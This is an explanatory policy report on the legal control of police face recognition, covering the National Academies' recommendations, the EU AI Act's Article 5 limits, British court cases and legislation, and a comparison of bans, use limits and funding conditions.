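In January 2024 a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, published *Facial Recognition Technology*, a study funded by Homeland Security and the FBI. The committee did not think a ban on every use was practicable or necessarily desirable. It recommended that Congress consider a law, that the president consider an order on federal use, and that the Justice and Homeland Security departments work with outside experts to develop common standards for police. Police forces would have to meet these standards to receive federal grants. The committee also recommended training and certification for users, and continued testing by NIST.

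Very little of this has happened. Congress has passed no law. In January 2025 President Trump revoked a 2022 order on policing under which the departments had been working on joint guidance about face recognition. Homeland Security then dropped its department-wide limits. NIST still runs its tests. The White House budget office's requirements for high-impact AI systems are the nearest thing to a federal standard, but an agency's own chief AI officer can waive them.

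### The EU's limits on live identification

The European Parliament wanted a complete ban on live biometric surveillance in 2023, but the final deal that December did not include one, according to Biometric Update's *Real time remote biometrics banned in EU with final green light*. Article 5 of the AI Act, in force since February 2025, bans police from using "real-time" remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces unless it is "strictly necessary" for one of three purposes.

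Police may search for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, and for missing people. They may also act to prevent a "specific, substantial and imminent threat" to people's lives or physical safety, or a "genuine and present or genuine and foreseeable threat of a terrorist attack". The remaining purpose, set out in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of *Article 5*, is to find or identify someone suspected of an offence listed in the Act's Annex II. The annex lists 16 kinds of serious crime, such as murder, rape and armed robbery. The offence must also carry a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned.

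Even then, police must be looking for a specific person. They must assess the effect on fundamental rights and get approval beforehand from a judge or an independent authority, though in an emergency they may start without approval and apply for it within 24 hours. They may not take a decision that harms someone based only on the software's result. The exceptions apply only in countries that pass a national law to permit them.

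Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, illustrates the ban in *Prohibited practices* with the example of police installing mobile cameras in a shopping mall to identify wanted people. A camera van in a London shopping street does much the same. The Metropolitan Police could not run its present deployments in an EU country, because they use a watch list of more than 17,000 people and involve no judge.

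The rules are looser for searches of recordings. Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) explains that the Act distinguishes live systems from those that search footage collected earlier. Police who search recordings for a suspect must request authorisation within 48 hours, except when first identifying a suspect. They may not run untargeted searches with no link to a crime. These requirements are part of the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026.

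A 2026 amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in fields such as biometrics and migration, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The delay matters for searches like those that Hungary's 2025 law allows after a banned march. The amendment also added a ban to Article 5 on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, as *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's regulator, AKOS, explains. It did not change the limits on live identification.

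The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that no authority had announced any action under the Act's bans a year after they took effect, and that responsibility for enforcing them was scattered among many national bodies. Police may be obeying the bans, regulators may not yet be looking for violations, or both.

The Act also excludes much of what this history describes. INNOQ's *Article 2*, an annotated copy of the 2024 text, lists scientific research and military and national security uses among the exclusions. A European program like BRIAR could have developed its software, and an intelligence agency could have used it for national security, without breaching the Act. The Act would apply only once a police force used the software against ordinary crime.

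### Bridges and the rules for British police

British police had used live face recognition for four years before a court found fault with it. South Wales Police ran it on about 50 occasions between May 2017 and April 2019 and scanned an estimated 500,000 faces. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, was near the cameras twice, in a Cardiff shopping street and outside a defence exhibition, and sued with the support of the campaign group Liberty. He lost in 2019, but in August 2020 the Court of Appeal upheld three of his five grounds of appeal in *The Queen (on the application of Edward Bridges) v The Chief Constable* (2020).

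The judges found that police had no clear guidance on where they could use the system or whom they could put on a watch list, which left officers too much discretion to interfere with private life. The force's data protection assessment was deficient because it assumed that the system did not infringe privacy rights. The force had also failed to take reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, though the court saw no clear evidence of such bias.

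But the court held that the use was proportionate, because the potential benefits were great and the effect on Bridges was minor. Weighing a whole scheme's benefits against the intrusion on one passer-by will usually favour the scheme, even if it scans half a million people. The court therefore told police to write better rules. A year later, the Home Office paid for the National Physical Laboratory's bias test, the kind of enquiry the judges had found missing.

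The Metropolitan Police rewrote its policy on live face recognition in September 2024, and the High Court upheld it on 21 April 2026. Shaun Thompson, whom the software had matched to a picture of his brother, brought the case with Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch. The policy allows police to use the technology at hotspots for crime or missing people, at protective security operations, and where intelligence suggests that a particular person will be present. In *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), the judges found that these limits, together with rules on watch lists and senior approval, kept decisions from depending on an officer's whim.

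The Met won on a narrow question. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, explains that the claimants asked only whether the policy was clear and foreseeable. The court did not decide whether the deployments were necessary, and it called the policy's application to permanent cameras such as Croydon's "speculation". The claimants barely pressed the argument about discrimination. Thompson intends to appeal. Page also explains that the Met identifies hotspots by dividing London into hexagons and scoring each one on three years of crime data. Those in the top quarter of each local command's area count as hotspots, so every command has some, however low its crime.

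### Britain's planned law

In December 2025 ministers asked for views on a dedicated law in *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) and promised to respond within 12 weeks. They responded on 4 November 2026, nearly nine months after the consultation closed. By then the Met had announced fixed cameras for the West End.

In *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), the Home Office promises a statute covering police and other public bodies, and a single independent oversight body with powers to enforce standards. The Home Office says this body could ask a court for an injunction to stop a force from using the technology. Independent testers would have to check the software for bias by age, sex and race. Police could use face recognition only when officers "believe wanted people could be present in an area",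 a condition that would exclude few busy streets in a city as large as London with watch lists as long as the Met's.

William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, oversees police use of these technologies. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), dated 17 November, he welcomed the plan but raised questions it had left open: how the law would measure necessity and proportionality, who would judge whether a particular use works, and whether the new body would have enough money. The Police Reform Bill, which is to contain these rules, had still not reached Parliament. Webster also expects face recognition to spread to body-worn cameras and drones.

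Scotland has no live face recognition and may have a law governing it before police start using it. According to Computer Weekly, Scotland's justice secretary, Neil Gray, wrote that Scottish police were at least two years from a workable business case and that ministers would watch how Westminster designed its law.

### Three ways to control it

The three main proposals from campaigners, regulators and researchers are to ban government use, to regulate use but leave research free, and to attach conditions to research funding. The table gives estimates of what each would have changed had it been in place from the start.

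| Episode | Ban on government use | Legal limits on use | Conditions on research funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web photographs in the Janus benchmarks | No change | No change | Volunteers, or people who had agreed |
| Spread of Horus to other agencies | No legal use for it | Listed purposes only | Transfer only on IARPA's terms |
| Wrongful arrests after police searches | None, if the ban covered local police | Fewer, if police needed independent evidence | No change |
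| Mobile Fortify | No street scans | Tests first, and no match treated as final | Little or no change |
| London's camera vans | No deployments | Shorter watch lists or fewer places | No change |
| BRIAR | Research possible, but fewer users | Research possible, with limits on later use | Limits on who could receive the software |

#### Banning government use

Supporters of a ban argue that accuracy is beside the point, because a system that made no errors would be the most effective way to track everyone. They also doubt that rules can limit where the data goes. Lia Holland, in Fight for the Future's *Fight endorses ICE Out of Our Faces Act* (2026), points out that the government ends up with a file of people's movements and associations whether ICE runs the search, a shop's cameras feed it, or a local office shares its records. Compliance with a ban is also easy to check, since any use violates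 it.

Politicians loosened American city bans when crime rose, and officers sometimes asked another force to search instead. A ban also prevents the most justifiable uses, such as identifying abused children. Lawmakers can exempt those uses, as Vermont did, and Statewatch takes a similar line in its *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework*, asking for prohibition in most cases and tight limits on the rest. But every exception keeps the software, the galleries and the trained staff in place, which makes the next exception easier.

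#### Regulating use and leaving research free

Most governments and many regulators prefer to regulate the use of face recognition and leave the research alone. The *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation* (2026), from Britain's data protection regulator, supports police use that is lawful, proportionate and transparent. The case for leaving research alone is that the same methods unlock phones, find missing children and watch crowds, so nobody can tell good research from bad when the grant is awarded. Research also exposes faults, as NIST's study of demographic differences did. If one country stopped, others would continue, and Russian and Chinese companies were already winning IARPA's own contest in 2017.

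The weak point is that the law lags behind police use. StopWatch, a British group that monitors police stops, argues that forces deploy the technology first and look for a legal basis afterwards. British police first tried live face recognition in 2016, and ten years later no bill has reached Parliament. *Liberty slams Met on facial recognition* (Foot, 2026) reports that Liberty's director, Akiko Hart, wanted the Met to pause until a law exists. Computer Weekly's *Civil society* (2026) reports that digital rights groups sent the government a list of minimum protections that month. The Met would lose some arrests during a pause, but the government would have a reason to legislate quickly.

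Who makes the rules matters as much as what they contain. A department can drop its own policy, as Homeland Security did. A statute that gave people the right to sue might have stopped Mobile Fortify, because ICE would have had to defend in court its claim that a match outweighs a birth certificate, probably within weeks of the first wrongful detention.

#### Conditions on the money

A funder can set conditions that the law does not. IARPA could have required Janus contractors to use only the faces of people who had consented, to publish error rates for each demographic group, and not to give the software to any domestic agency without a published legal basis. Congress set a precedent in 2003 when it used the defence budget to end Total Information Awareness. The National Academies' committee also wanted funding conditions, but on grants to police forces rather than laboratories.

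Funding conditions bind only those who accept the money. Clearview had private investors and NEC sells its own product, so a stricter IARPA contract would not have affected either company. Consent rules could also have made the Janus benchmarks smaller and less varied, because volunteers rarely include people photographed over many years in many countries. Conditions on transfer depend on enforcement by the agency, which in this case wanted its software to reach users.

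Funding conditions have the most force where the government is almost the only customer, as it is for recognition at hundreds of metres. Funders can also set them before anyone uses a tool. Later in 2026, senators objected to a Homeland Security proposal to develop smart glasses with biometric recognition, according to *Senators Markey, Merkley, Colleagues Sound the Alarm on Homeland Security Proposal*, from Jeff Merkley's office. A funding condition is easiest to add while a tool is still a proposal. IARPA could still add one to Video LINCS, its programme for following people from camera to camera, before any agency receives the software.
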